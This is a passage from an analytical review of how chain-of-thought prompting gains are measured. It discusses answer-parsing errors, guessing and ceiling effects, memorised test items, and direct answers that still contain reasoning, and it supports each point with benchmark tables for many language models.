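The word-sum task is an even clearer counterexample, because it does not have to be done in sequence. Eight numbers can be added in three rounds: four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last two sums. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their task can in theory be done in parallel, but large models failed at it without written steps. So what a model has learned to do in one pass seems to matter more than what its architecture allows. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, but they scored 6.9 and 18.5 percent on GSM8K when answering directly. The theory describes only what written steps make possible, so it also cannot explain why chain of thought makes some tasks worse, such as the artificial grammar task.

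A recent experiment made a model's direct answers more accurate than its chain-of-thought answers, but it does not show that the model could have found those answers without written steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed Llama 3.1 8B's internal state once, just before it began a direct answer. This raised its average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent. Chain of thought reached 69 percent and used about ten times as many tokens. The researchers calculated a separate change for each question from the model's own chains of thought on that question, and they used the correct answer to decide which internal states to move towards. Those states may already have contained the results of the written steps.

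## How answer parsing, chance levels and ceilings distort the gain

Anything that affects a model's score more with one prompt than with the other will change the gain, even if the reasoning makes no difference. The scoring program may misread some replies, lucky guesses may inflate the direct-answer score, or the questions may be too easy for accuracy to rise much. These problems also affect comparisons between types of task, because the answer formats differ.

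### Unreadable answers

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, whether or not it writes out its reasoning. The scoring program cannot read 10 of its replies to the direct prompt and counts them as wrong. The model knew 8 of those 10 answers, so its score falls to 72. With chain of thought, every reply is readable and the score is 80. The experiment shows a gain of 8 points, although the reasoning did not change any answers. If the unreadable replies had come with chain of thought instead, the experiment would show a loss of 8 points.

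When the true accuracy is the same with both prompts, the false gain is:

false gain = (share unreadable with direct answers − share unreadable with chain of thought) × true accuracy

The same difference in unreadable replies therefore distorts the measured gain more on easy datasets. Most of the unreadable direct answers on a hard mathematics dataset would have been wrong anyway, but on easy science or commonsense questions nearly all of them would have been right and are scored as wrong. The real gains are also small on these easy datasets.

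Sprague and colleagues published the share of unreadable replies for every model and dataset. The highest zero-shot rates were both on GPQA, at 15.2 percent with direct answers and 15.0 percent with chain of thought. About 93 percent of the rates were 5 percent or less. The table below shows some of the gains recalculated from readable replies only, assuming that unreadable ones were originally counted as wrong. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last two are percentage points.

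| Model and dataset | Unreadable, direct | Unreadable, chain of thought | Gain as scored | Gain on readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ARC Challenge | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B, ARC Challenge | 10.7 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, StrategyQA | 11.7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o, LSAT reading comprehension | 9.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PIQA | 0.9 | 4.6 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
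| Claude 3 Haiku, GSM8K | 12.7 | 0.3 | 66.5 | 63.4 |

The recalculated gains are estimates, because the unreadable replies may have been right more or less often than the readable ones. For GPT-4o mini on ARC Challenge, the true gain could be between 0.7 points (if all the unreadable direct answers were right) and 10.7 points (if they were all wrong).

The same calculation for all 14 models reduces the average gain on ARC Challenge from 2.5 points to about 0.7. On ARC Easy, the average gain was 0.8 points, and unreadable replies were 1.0 point more common with direct answers, so the whole gain could be due to scoring. Unreadable replies can also make chain of thought look worse than it is. On CommonsenseQA, they were more common with chain of thought, which could explain about half of the average loss of 1.3 points.

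### How large extraction errors can get

Recent work on answer extraction shows that the errors can be much larger than this.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested 36 open models on 15 tasks, six of them multiple choice. They told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, and scored the replies with a program that looks for that pattern. They compared the program's verdicts with those of a large language model that saw the question, the reply and the correct answer. Human labels on a sample agreed with the language model's verdicts 97.5 percent of the time.

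On multiple-choice tasks, the program understated accuracy by 23.8 points for Qwen-3 32B and 23.3 for Llama-3 8B. It was off by at most 0.3 points for the four Gemma-3 models. Larger models did not always have smaller errors, since the program understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 4B by only 3.2 points. For the two models with the largest errors, the program usually found an answer, but the answer did not match the key.

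In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), a model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter, so two extraction rules returned text that would not match the answer key. A third returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

Neither of these studies compared direct answers with chain of thought, so they show how large the errors can be but not which prompt the errors favour. But a 23-point error that affected only one of the two prompts would be larger than the average gain on any dataset outside mathematics in the 14-model experiment.

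Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, isolated the effect of the extraction rule by generating Qwen3-8B's replies to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once and scoring the same text in three ways. Accuracy was 90.4 percent when the program took the last number in the reply, 87.9 percent when it took only a number after a fixed marker, and 54.6 percent when it searched for looser patterns, such as an equals sign near the end. The loose rule sometimes picked up an intermediate result. Direct answers contain no intermediate results, so a rule like this would lower the chain-of-thought score much more than the direct-answer score and hide part of a real gain.

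A limit on reply length has a similar effect, because it can cut off long replies, while direct answers fit within almost any limit. When Verma allowed Qwen3-8B only 256 tokens per reply, 59.2 percent of its replies on GSM8K were cut off and it scored 51.6 percent. With 1,024 tokens, 0.2 percent were cut off and it scored 93.2 percent.

Multiple-choice tests allow another kind of error, because a program can score a direct answer without the model writing anything, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters at a given position. On 1,000 MMLU questions, a model that Verma's records identify as Qwen3-14B scored 77.2 percent when it wrote its answer, but 21.1 percent when the program compared letter probabilities at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put the answer. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. An experimenter who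 used the faulty method for direct answers but read the written answers after a chain of thought could find a gain of more than 50 points on a test of knowledge, even if reasoning did not help.

Reasoning models can break older scoring programs. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested a software library that measures models' confidence in their answers. With reasoning switched on, the library's answer step returned only the marker that opens the reasoning and a line break on all 500 questions, for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

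Some scoring errors affect both prompts equally. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring function for multilingual mathematics problems that assumes a point marks decimals and drops the zeros after it, so it would read the German "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1. Such errors can shrink a gain but cannot create one. If the scorer misreads a tenth of the correct answers with both prompts, a true gain of 30 points is measured as 27.

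Fixed answer options avoid some of these problems but change the task. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, asked models each question with and without the relevant policy clause. At first, 168 of 3,042 combinations of model and question were wrong both times, partly because exact matching rejected correct answers that were worded differently. After the researchers gave nine free-text questions fixed options, the number fell to 77. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from fairer scoring and how much from the easier task of recognising an answer in a list.

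*ABCD* (2026) notes that the usual scoring code for MMLU-Pro picks a random option when it cannot find an answer in a reply. With ten options, the guess is right only about one time in ten, so it does little to correct the score. In that study's tests on MMLU-Pro, the main extraction rule worked on over 95 percent of replies for most models, but on only about 70 to 80 percent for two DeepSeek models.

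### Guessing and default answers

Multiple-choice questions make real gains look smaller, because a model gets some questions right by guessing. Suppose a model knows 40 percent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. It scores 40 + 30 = 70 percent. If reasoning lets it work out another 20 percent of the answers, it scores 60 + 20 = 80 percent. The gain is 10 points, whereas the same improvement on questions that require a number would add 20 points.

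This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to commonsense questions, because several commonsense datasets have only two answer options. But correcting for chance at most doubles the gain on a dataset. Doubling the average gains from the experiment with 14 models would give 1.8 points for commonsense and 4.0 for soft reasoning, still far below the 27.6 for mathematics.

Scores below chance can also distort the gain. Each ContextHub question has three possible answers (true, false or neither), so random guessing would get about 33 percent right. On the easier deductive questions, Llama 2 7B scored 8.3 percent with direct answers and 47.7 percent with chain of thought. None of its direct answers were unreadable. The most likely explanation for the low score is that the model had a default answer that was seldom right, but Sprague and colleagues do not list the answers it chose.

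It gained 39.4 points, but 25 of those only brought it up to the level of guessing. The other 14.4 are better evidence that reasoning helped. Llama 3.1 8B gained 27.4 points on the same questions, 10 of which only brought it up to the level of guessing.

Across the four parts of ContextHub, 15 of the 56 direct scores were below one third, compared with one of the chain-of-thought scores. Raising every score below one third to one third reduces the average gain from 10.7 points to about 8.6.

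A similar bias shows up in *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 4,084 ten-option questions about fitness tracker data. Llama-3.2-3B chose one letter in 51.5 percent of its direct answers, but with chain of thought its most common letter made up only 13.5 percent.

The model's accuracy rose only from 17.9 to 19.6 percent, though. Lee and colleagues had spread the correct answers evenly over the ten letters, so a default letter was right about as often as a random guess. A default answer can produce a large false gain only if it is right less often than a random guess. A model can also stop defaulting to one letter without answering many more questions correctly.

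Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, chose its most common letter for 14.5 percent of answers without chain of thought and 10.6 percent with it, while its accuracy rose from 40.6 to 60.2 percent. Its letter bias was too small to explain a gain of nearly 20 points.

### The GPQA scores

On GPQA, where guessing gets 25 percent, all 14 models scored close to chance, from 18.1 to 25.9 percent with direct answers and from 21.0 to 28.3 percent with chain of thought. With 448 questions, the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 2 points, so 26 of the 28 scores are within two standard errors of chance. The other two are slightly below that range, and both are direct scores from models with many unreadable replies.

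The low GPQA scores are surprising for the stronger models. With chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 72.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, even though that test has ten options, but only 23.7 percent on GPQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.4 and 25.4 percent. Neither model gave any unreadable answers on GPQA, so unreadable answers cannot explain the low scores. Worked examples did not help the models that Sprague and colleagues tested with them, which scored between 19.9 and 27.2 percent. In a later experiment by Xia and colleagues, however, Qwen3.5 35B scored far above chance with both prompts.

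It is unclear why GPT-4o lost 2.2 points on GPQA, but the loss lowers its average gain on mathematics. GPQA counts as one of the four mathematical datasets, and the average gain is 26.8 points with it and 36.5 without it.

### Ceilings

A model that already answers 98 percent of questions correctly cannot gain more than 2 points. On ARC Easy, the 14 models averaged 92.8 percent with direct answers, and eight of them scored above 95. The small gain there is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps with science questions.

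One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that chain of thought removes:

share of errors removed = gain / (100 − accuracy with direct answers)

The next table applies this to the category averages from the experiment with 14 models.

| Category | Errors with direct answers | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 77.4% | 27.6 | 36% |
| Symbolic | 54.8% | 10.9 | 20% |
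| Knowledge | 26.7% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 41.7% | 2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 25.2% | 0.9 | 4% |

The order stays the same, but knowledge tasks move much closer to symbolic ones. The gap between 10.9 and 4.2 points is therefore partly due to how few knowledge questions the models got wrong to begin with.

Commonsense still ranks last even though the models got a quarter of those questions wrong. The ceiling may be below 100 percent, because the answer key can be debatable. In Kojima and colleagues' toy car example, "house" is wrong but plausible. No model scored above 87.4 percent on CommonsenseQA with either zero-shot prompt. But even if the highest possible score were 88 percent, the models could have gained almost 9 points on average, since their direct answers averaged 79.2 percent.

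### Memorised test questions

Models may have memorised some of the test answers, which would raise their direct scores and hide part of the gain. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge this and give four reasons to trust their general conclusions:

1. They tested models of different sizes, including small ones that have less capacity to memorise.
2. Models are unlikely to have memorised much of a dataset on which their direct answers are poor, such as GSM8K-Hard.
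3. They included newer datasets, such as MuSR and BiGGen Bench.
4. Their meta-analysis covers papers submitted in 2023, which used older models trained at various times.

The first reason is the most convincing. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B each gained only 0.5 points on commonsense questions, although the 8B model gained 31.8 on mathematics. If memorisation were hiding a large benefit on commonsense questions, the smaller model should have gained more on them than the larger one.

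The second reason supports the large gains on mathematics, but memorisation may also hide gains elsewhere, which is a more serious worry. The third helps only a little, because the BiGGen Bench comparison tests planning before a free-form reply, and MuSR showed a gain of 5.2 points. The fourth is weak for old datasets. CommonsenseQA dates from 2018, so even the older models could have seen it.

Memorisation could also make a gain look larger. A model that has seen worked solutions in training may be able to reproduce the steps in a chain of thought but not give the answer directly. Sprague and colleagues used GSM8K-Hard partly to guard against memorised GSM8K problems, and the average gain was 30.6 points, compared with 52.2 on GSM8K. The larger numbers in GSM8K-Hard also make the calculations harder, so this difference does not show how much memorisation contributed. But a gain of 30.6 points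 on altered problems is hard to explain by memorised solutions alone.

### Effects on the ranking

Unreadable answers could easily change the order of datasets with small gains, such as ARC Challenge, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, but mathematics would still have the largest gains in this experiment. Even if every unreadable direct answer on GSM8K had been correct, the average gain would have fallen only from 52.2 to about 50 points.

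Chance levels and ceilings mostly affect the size of the gains. They exaggerate the gap between mathematics and commonsense, and between symbolic tasks and knowledge, but correcting for them does not reverse either comparison. The strange results on GPQA narrow the gap between mathematics and commonsense by lowering the average for mathematics.

Memorisation is harder to rule out because the scores do not show which answers a model had seen during training. It could change the ranking of knowledge, commonsense and soft reasoning, whose averages are only a few points apart. New questions of each type, written after the models were trained, would be the best way to test this.

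When a published comparison doesn't report how many answers were unreadable, a scoring error could be large enough to make almost any task appear to gain the most from chain-of-thought prompting. Scoring the same replies by both format and content, as Ariel and colleagues did in 2026, can expose such errors. In the experiment with 14 models, the published rates of unreadable answers are low enough to trust the large gains on mathematics, but a gain of 2 or 3 points on a single dataset needs to be checked against those rates first.

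## When the direct answer already contains reasoning

Even if the scoring program reads every reply correctly, the measured gain can understate the benefit of chain of thought, because the model may have reasoned in its "direct" answers too. Some of the benefit then raises both scores and cancels out in the difference. Ariel and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing requested direct answers with forced ones from the same models. They mainly wanted to know which models benefit from chain of thought, but their results also affect the comparison between tasks.

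### Two ways to get a direct answer

The study covered 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones with up to 675 billion, and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH, of which the study used the 398 with numeric answers) and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The models answered in three ways:

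- **Chain of thought:** the prompt includes "Let's think step by step" and asks for the final answer in a box.
- **Requested baseline:** the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working, and the model writes its whole reply itself.
- **Forced baseline:** the prompt is the same, but a program writes the opening of the box at the start of the model's reply. The model continues from there, and the program stops it after at most 16 tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names).

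One MATH-500 question asks what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote 84 tokens, explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and correctly answered 3/2. When the program had already written the start of the answer box, forcing an immediate answer, the model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it wrote 218 tokens and answered correctly. Chain of thought therefore improves the result on this question only when compared with the forced answer.

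Ariel and colleagues repeated all this with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, so that no single wording would decide the result.

### How often models reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit of the forced baseline, and write *w* for the share of long answers. *w* averaged 43 percent on both GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0 to 100 percent across individual models.

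A long answer may only repeat the question or add a polite opening. A language model therefore checked about 2,500 requested answers for reasoning, defined as at least one step that the question did not already state, such as a calculation. It found such a step in 63 percent of the long answers on GSM8K, 68 percent on MATH-500 and 44 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1 percent of the short ones. Multiplying these figures by *w* suggests that unwanted reasoning was about twice as common in mathematics, appearing in about 27 percent of all requested answers on GSM8K and 29 percent on MATH-500, compared with 14 percent on BIG-Bench Hard.

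This reasoning made the answers more accurate. When models answered MATH-500 questions at length, they were right 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9 percent with chain of thought. Models also gave long answers more often on harder questions, where written steps are more likely to help.

The results depended heavily on the wording of the request. With no instruction about working, every requested answer on GSM8K was long. When the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third were still long. Across four milder wordings, forced accuracy barely changed, but average requested accuracy ranged from 6.8 to 17.8 points above it, so rewording one sentence could change the measured gain by 11 points.

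### Estimating the hidden gain

Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with chain of thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers. If C is accuracy with chain of thought and F is forced accuracy, then:

requested accuracy = *w* × C + (1 − *w*) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain against the requested baseline:

requested gain = (1 − *w*) × (C − F) = (1 − *w*) × forced gain

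Qwen4-Max's results fit the formula well. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, 79 percent of its requested answers were long, and chain-of-thought prompting gained 16.0 points over forced answers. The formula predicts a gain over requested answers of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, and the measured gain was 2.7.

For the 29 open models, the formula is better at ranking models than at predicting the size of the gain. On GSM8K, their replies were correct 81.1 percent of the time with chain of thought, 35.1 percent when a direct answer was requested and 25.5 percent when one was forced. Chain of thought therefore gained 55.6 points over forced direct answers and 46.0 over requested ones. With *w* at 43 percent, the formula predicts a requested gain of about 32 points. This is too low because *w* counts many long answers that contain no reasoning. Replacing *w* with 27 percent, the share of answers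 that did contain reasoning, gives about 41 points, which is closer.

The formula fails on HotpotQA. Many of its answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning, and only 20 percent of the answers over 16 tokens contained any. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens doesn't help, because it misses 87 percent of the answers with reasoning. Before the correction, which model gained more depended on the baseline in 84 of 406 pairs. After it, the corrected and requested gains ranked the two models differently in 88 pairs.

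### Which models appear to gain most

Switching baselines changed which of two models gained more in about a fifth of pairs on each of the four benchmarks. Switching between two random prompt templates with the same baseline changed the order in only 4 to 8 percent of pairs on the three main benchmarks, so wording did not cause most of the reversals. Results for the six larger models were similar, and their size did not predict how often they gave long answers on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 70B gave them 41 percent of the time, while Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, almost never did.

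The common claim that stronger models benefit more from chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, each additional point of forced accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of forced gain. With the requested baseline, the figure was 0.03, so stronger models gained barely more than weaker ones.

These differences matter when choosing which models should use chain of thought. Suppose a company can afford it for only a third of its models and asks the rest for direct answers. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains instead of requested gains would lose 13.1 points of accuracy per chosen model.

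### Which tasks appear to gain most

The next table gives the gain on each benchmark in percentage points. The first two columns of figures are medians for the 29 open models (28 on BIG-Bench Hard). The Qwen4-Max figures use the same 100 questions per benchmark for both baselines.

| Benchmark | Open models, requested | Open models, forced | Qwen4-Max, requested | Qwen4-Max, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
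| GSM8K | 50.6 | 59.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 20.5 | 23.7 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

For the open models, the benchmarks rank in the same order with both baselines. HotpotQA gains almost nothing with either, which fits the small gains on multi-hop questions in the pooled papers.

For Qwen4-Max, BIG-Bench Hard seems to benefit more than twice as much as competition mathematics when the baseline is requested answers, but the two benefit nearly equally when the baseline is forced answers. The best-known MATH-500 gains for this model, 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 over forced answers, come from the larger run on 398 questions. They are not strictly comparable with the BIG-Bench Hard gains of 8.0 and 16.2, which come from the 100-question sample. The figures in the table avoid this mismatch and lead to the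 same conclusion.

The gain on GSM8K is even 1 point below the gain on HotpotQA when the baseline is a requested direct answer. With only 100 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Still, these gains alone give no reason to think that this model needs written steps more for arithmetic than for questions about Wikipedia.

High scores also limit the gains on mathematics, since Qwen4-Max got 90.2 percent of the GSM8K questions right even when forced to answer directly. To account for this, we can compare the share of errors that chain of thought removed. Against the forced baseline, it removed about 93 percent on MATH-500, 67 percent on BIG-Bench Hard and 62 percent on GSM8K, but only about 6 percent on HotpotQA. Against the requested baseline, the shares were 73, 50, 27 and 7 percent, in the same order. Some of the HotpotQA errors may be correct answers in different words, which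 exact matching rejects, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The type of task therefore still matters for a model this strong, although this is hard to see in the raw gains over the requested baseline.

On BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on algorithmic tasks by 14.5 points more than on language tasks when compared with requested answers, and by 18.2 points more when compared with forced answers. The comparison with requested answers again understated the advantage of symbolic tasks.

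The formula helps explain why. If models reason in 40 percent of their direct answers, a gain of 50 points shrinks to 30, while a gain of 1 point shrinks to 0.6. Reasoning in the direct answers therefore takes many points only from gains that are large to begin with. For a 10-point gain on commonsense questions to shrink to 1 point, models would have to reason in about 90 percent of their direct answers.

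### When models keep reasoning

Whether a direct answer contains reasoning depends strongly on the answer format. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their reasoning modes off or, for Gemini 3 Flash, at the lowest setting. A language model checked each reply for explicit reasoning, and it agreed with five human raters 98.8 percent of the time on a sample of 600. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained reasoning.

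| Type of question | Benchmarks | No request to be brief | Asked for the answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | BoolQ, StrategyQA | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | MMLU, MMLU-Pro | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open answer | GSM8K, MATH | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The open-answer questions are all mathematics, so any apparent effect of format in this comparison could be due to subject instead. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrote numerical questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro in other formats and gave them to Qwen3-32B without asking it to be brief. The model reasoned in 87 percent of its replies when it had to choose an option, 90 percent when it had to produce the number, and 37 percent when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

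How often a model reasons also depends on the subject. On ordinary four-option MMLU questions, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 4 percent of its replies in the humanities, 11 percent in the social sciences and 60 percent in science and mathematics. The other three models with a breakdown by subject also reasoned most in science and mathematics. Mathematics benchmarks usually combine calculation with an open answer, so baselines that request a direct answer are especially likely to contain reasoning. Commonsense benchmarks are mostly multiple choice or yes-or-no, so their baselines are less likely to contain it.

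In an extreme case, this can reverse the usual pattern. The next table compares two models from the same family, using scores that Lei and colleagues list. The gain is a model's accuracy when asked to think step by step minus its accuracy when asked for only the answer. "Obeyed" is the percentage of answer-only requests for which the model gave only the answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, gain | Qwen3-4B, obeyed | Qwen3-32B, gain | Qwen3-32B, obeyed |
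|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| MATH | −1.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.1 | 88.0 | 10.8 | 99.0 |
| MMLU | 6.0 | 97.1 | 3.5 | 99.5 |
| StrategyQA | 3.9 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 100.0 |
| BoolQ | −0.5 | 100.0 | −0.6 | 100.0 |

Qwen3-4B gains from chain of thought on exam questions and StrategyQA but not on mathematics, because it wrote out its solution to nearly every mathematics problem even when asked to answer directly. When Lei and colleagues began the model's response for it, its first answer was right on only 18.6 percent of a sample from the two mathematics sets, about 60 points below its average with chain of thought. On the other four benchmarks, both models nearly always answered directly when asked, and their gains from chain of thought are similar.

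The earlier *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models keep reasoning when users switch off their reasoning mode. It tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on MATH-500, GPQA and a set of harder competition problems. With the mode off, a language model classified 92 to 100 percent of the replies as containing reasoning. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens per reply with the mode off and 4,384 with it on.

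These figures are weak evidence that models fail to follow instructions, however, because the only prompt Wang and colleagues print includes the instruction to "reason step by step". The figures do show that the switch alone does not produce direct answers. Wang and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" as signs of reasoning, and treated Qwen2.5-7B as a model that does not reason because it wrote none of them on MATH-500. But its replies there averaged 703 tokens, far more than an answer alone needs, so they probably included ordinary working.

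Training can make the switch for turning reasoning mode off work better. On MATH-500, replies with the mode off fell from 1,086 to 586 tokens, with almost no change in accuracy, when the model was trained on more data and learned to reason before learning when not to. But 586 tokens is still much too long for a direct answer.

### Problems with forcing

Forcing a model to start with its answer leaves little room for reasoning, but it can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to reasoning. Lei and colleagues tested four models by beginning each reply with "The answer is" and an open box, then scoring the first answer. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions averaged 74.7 percent, compared with 83.9 percent when they only asked for the answer. Lost reasoning cannot explain the difference, because the models gave almost no reasoning on these questions when they were only asked for the answer.

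Most of the drop came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 56.0 percent. Across all tasks, about a third of its forced replies had no usable first answer, often because the model left the answer box empty or never closed it. The three Qwen models lost about a point or less on yes-or-no questions when their requested scores are weighted to the same mix of questions. Forcing can therefore make the baseline unusable for one model while barely affecting others.

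Lei and colleagues let the models keep writing after the first answer, and in 17 percent of the replies to mathematics questions, a later boxed answer differed from the first. In reply to a StrategyQA question, a Qwen model first answered that a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, then compared the sizes and changed its answer to "no". A forced baseline therefore has to stop the model after its first answer as well as start that answer. *AlphaOne* (2025) describes a similar problem in a small reasoning model, which usually kept reasoning after a program inserted the marker that should end the reasoning.

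Cutting replies short can itself distort the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B gave long answers to only 4 percent of MATH-500 questions, yet it scored 36.2 percent when asked for the answer and 50.7 percent when forced to begin with it. Beginning the answer evidently helped the model, for unknown reasons, and so made its gain from chain-of-thought look smaller.

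On HotpotQA, chain of thought raised DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score by 0.8 points over requested direct answers and by 8.4 points over forced ones. Most of the difference came from short answers, so hidden reasoning probably explains little of it. The forced baseline was probably lower because forcing disturbed the model. The forced result alone would make chain of thought look fairly useful on a task where it hardly helps.

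Forced answers can also cause format errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same DeepSeek model's forced answers scored 19.8 percent when only the required format counted, and 65.8 percent when correct answers in other formats counted too.

Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is right for every purpose. Someone who plans to ask a model for short answers should measure the gain against such answers, whether or not they contain reasoning. The forced baseline is more informative about which tasks benefit from written steps, but I would trust it only where short requested answers are about as accurate as forced ones. Ariel and colleagues recommend that studies state how they obtained direct answers and report *w*, which requires only the lengths of the replies.

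### How exposed the 2024 findings are

The requested baseline that Sprague and colleagues used in their own runs probably contains little reasoning, because they checked that direct answers began early, in most cases within about 60 characters on average. A few replies could still be long. If a direct answer starts at character 20 and a worked solution takes 800 characters to reach the answer, an average of 60 would allow about 5 percent of the replies to contain a full solution. By the formula above, this would reduce a true gain of 55 points on GSM8K to about 52, the gain they measured. Shorter chains of thought could be more common without raising the average much, but they would hardly matter where the gain is small. Even if a quarter of the direct answers to commonsense questions contained reasoning, correcting for it would raise the average gain only from 0.9 points to 1.2.

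The meta-analysis is more vulnerable to this problem, because Sprague and colleagues describe no such check for the 110 papers they pooled. Mathematics gained less from chain-of-thought prompting in those papers than in their own experiments. Reasoning in the direct answers could explain the whole difference only if about 55 percent of those answers contained it. That is possible where a paper did not tell models whether to show their working, but the older models in those papers probably account for part of the difference.

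Direct answers are much less likely to contain reasoning in papers with few-shot baselines. When Ariel and colleagues showed the models five example questions with only their answers, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. Wei and colleagues used examples of this kind for their direct answers in 2022, as did BIG-Bench Hard. The examples can also make few-shot prompting look harmful. On GSM8K, they lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when direct answers were requested, apparently because the models stopped reasoning, but raised it by 2.9 points when direct answers were forced.

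Kojima and colleagues used no examples and ended their direct prompts with a phrase such as "The answer is". That probably worked well with the models of the time, which continued the text. It doesn't work with newer chat models if the phrase is in the user's message. When Lei and colleagues put it there, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B still wrote more than the answer on every GSM8K problem.

Hidden reasoning is therefore unlikely to have created the meta-analysis's main finding. It would have made the measured gains on mathematics and symbolic tasks too small, and it could have masked a large gain on the other tasks only if models had reasoned in nearly all of their direct answers. Intermediate gains, such as the average of 2.4 points that Park and colleagues found on logical reasoning, are the most likely to be misleading. If the models reasoned in half of their direct answers to logic questions,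 the true gain would be nearly 5 points.

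## Switching reasoning on and off in models trained to reason

Most of the comparisons so far used a prompt to make a model reason. Reasoning models write long chains of thought without being asked, and this reasoning again helps most with mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. But it also helps these models recall simple facts, which involves no calculation, and the newest models solve many mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning first.

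### Two comparisons and their weaknesses

The better comparison runs the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so the model has learned the same facts, but its behaviour in each mode depends on how developers trained that mode. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first taught its larger Qwen3 models to reason on problems from mathematics, code, logic and science, leaving out those that an older model could solve without a chain of thought. The company then trained them on replies with an empty reasoning block, for tasks that included creative writing and role-play as well as mathematics. The models therefore practised long reasoning mostly on symbolic tasks, so some of their improvement on such tasks with reasoning on may come from that practice.

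*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's replies to one set of competition problems averaged 4,677 tokens even with reasoning mode off. Comparisons of the two modes therefore often compare long reasoning with shorter reasoning, and can show a much smaller difference than comparisons of reasoning with direct answers.

Other studies compare a reasoning model with a related model that was not trained to reason. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), the "Think" versions of OLMo models beat the "Instruct" versions on tests of recall and of keeping track of changes, often by large margins. But the two versions were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

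Comparing models of different ages can be just as misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) withdrew a claim that reasoning makes models worse at emotional support. The claim rested on three reasoning models, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scoring below newer chat models such as GPT-5.4. Chat models had improved in the meantime, and comparisons within the same model did not support the claim.

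### Scores in both modes

The Qwen3 report lists scores with reasoning on and off for several models. The table shows some of these scores for two models, one with 235 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Scores are in percent or points out of 100.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 235B, off | 235B, on | 235B, difference | 32B, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 24.7 | 81.5 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
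| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 37.7 | 80.3 | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 35.3 | 70.7 | 35.4 | 34.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science | 62.9 | 71.1 | 8.2 | 13.8 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 91.2 | 98.0 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
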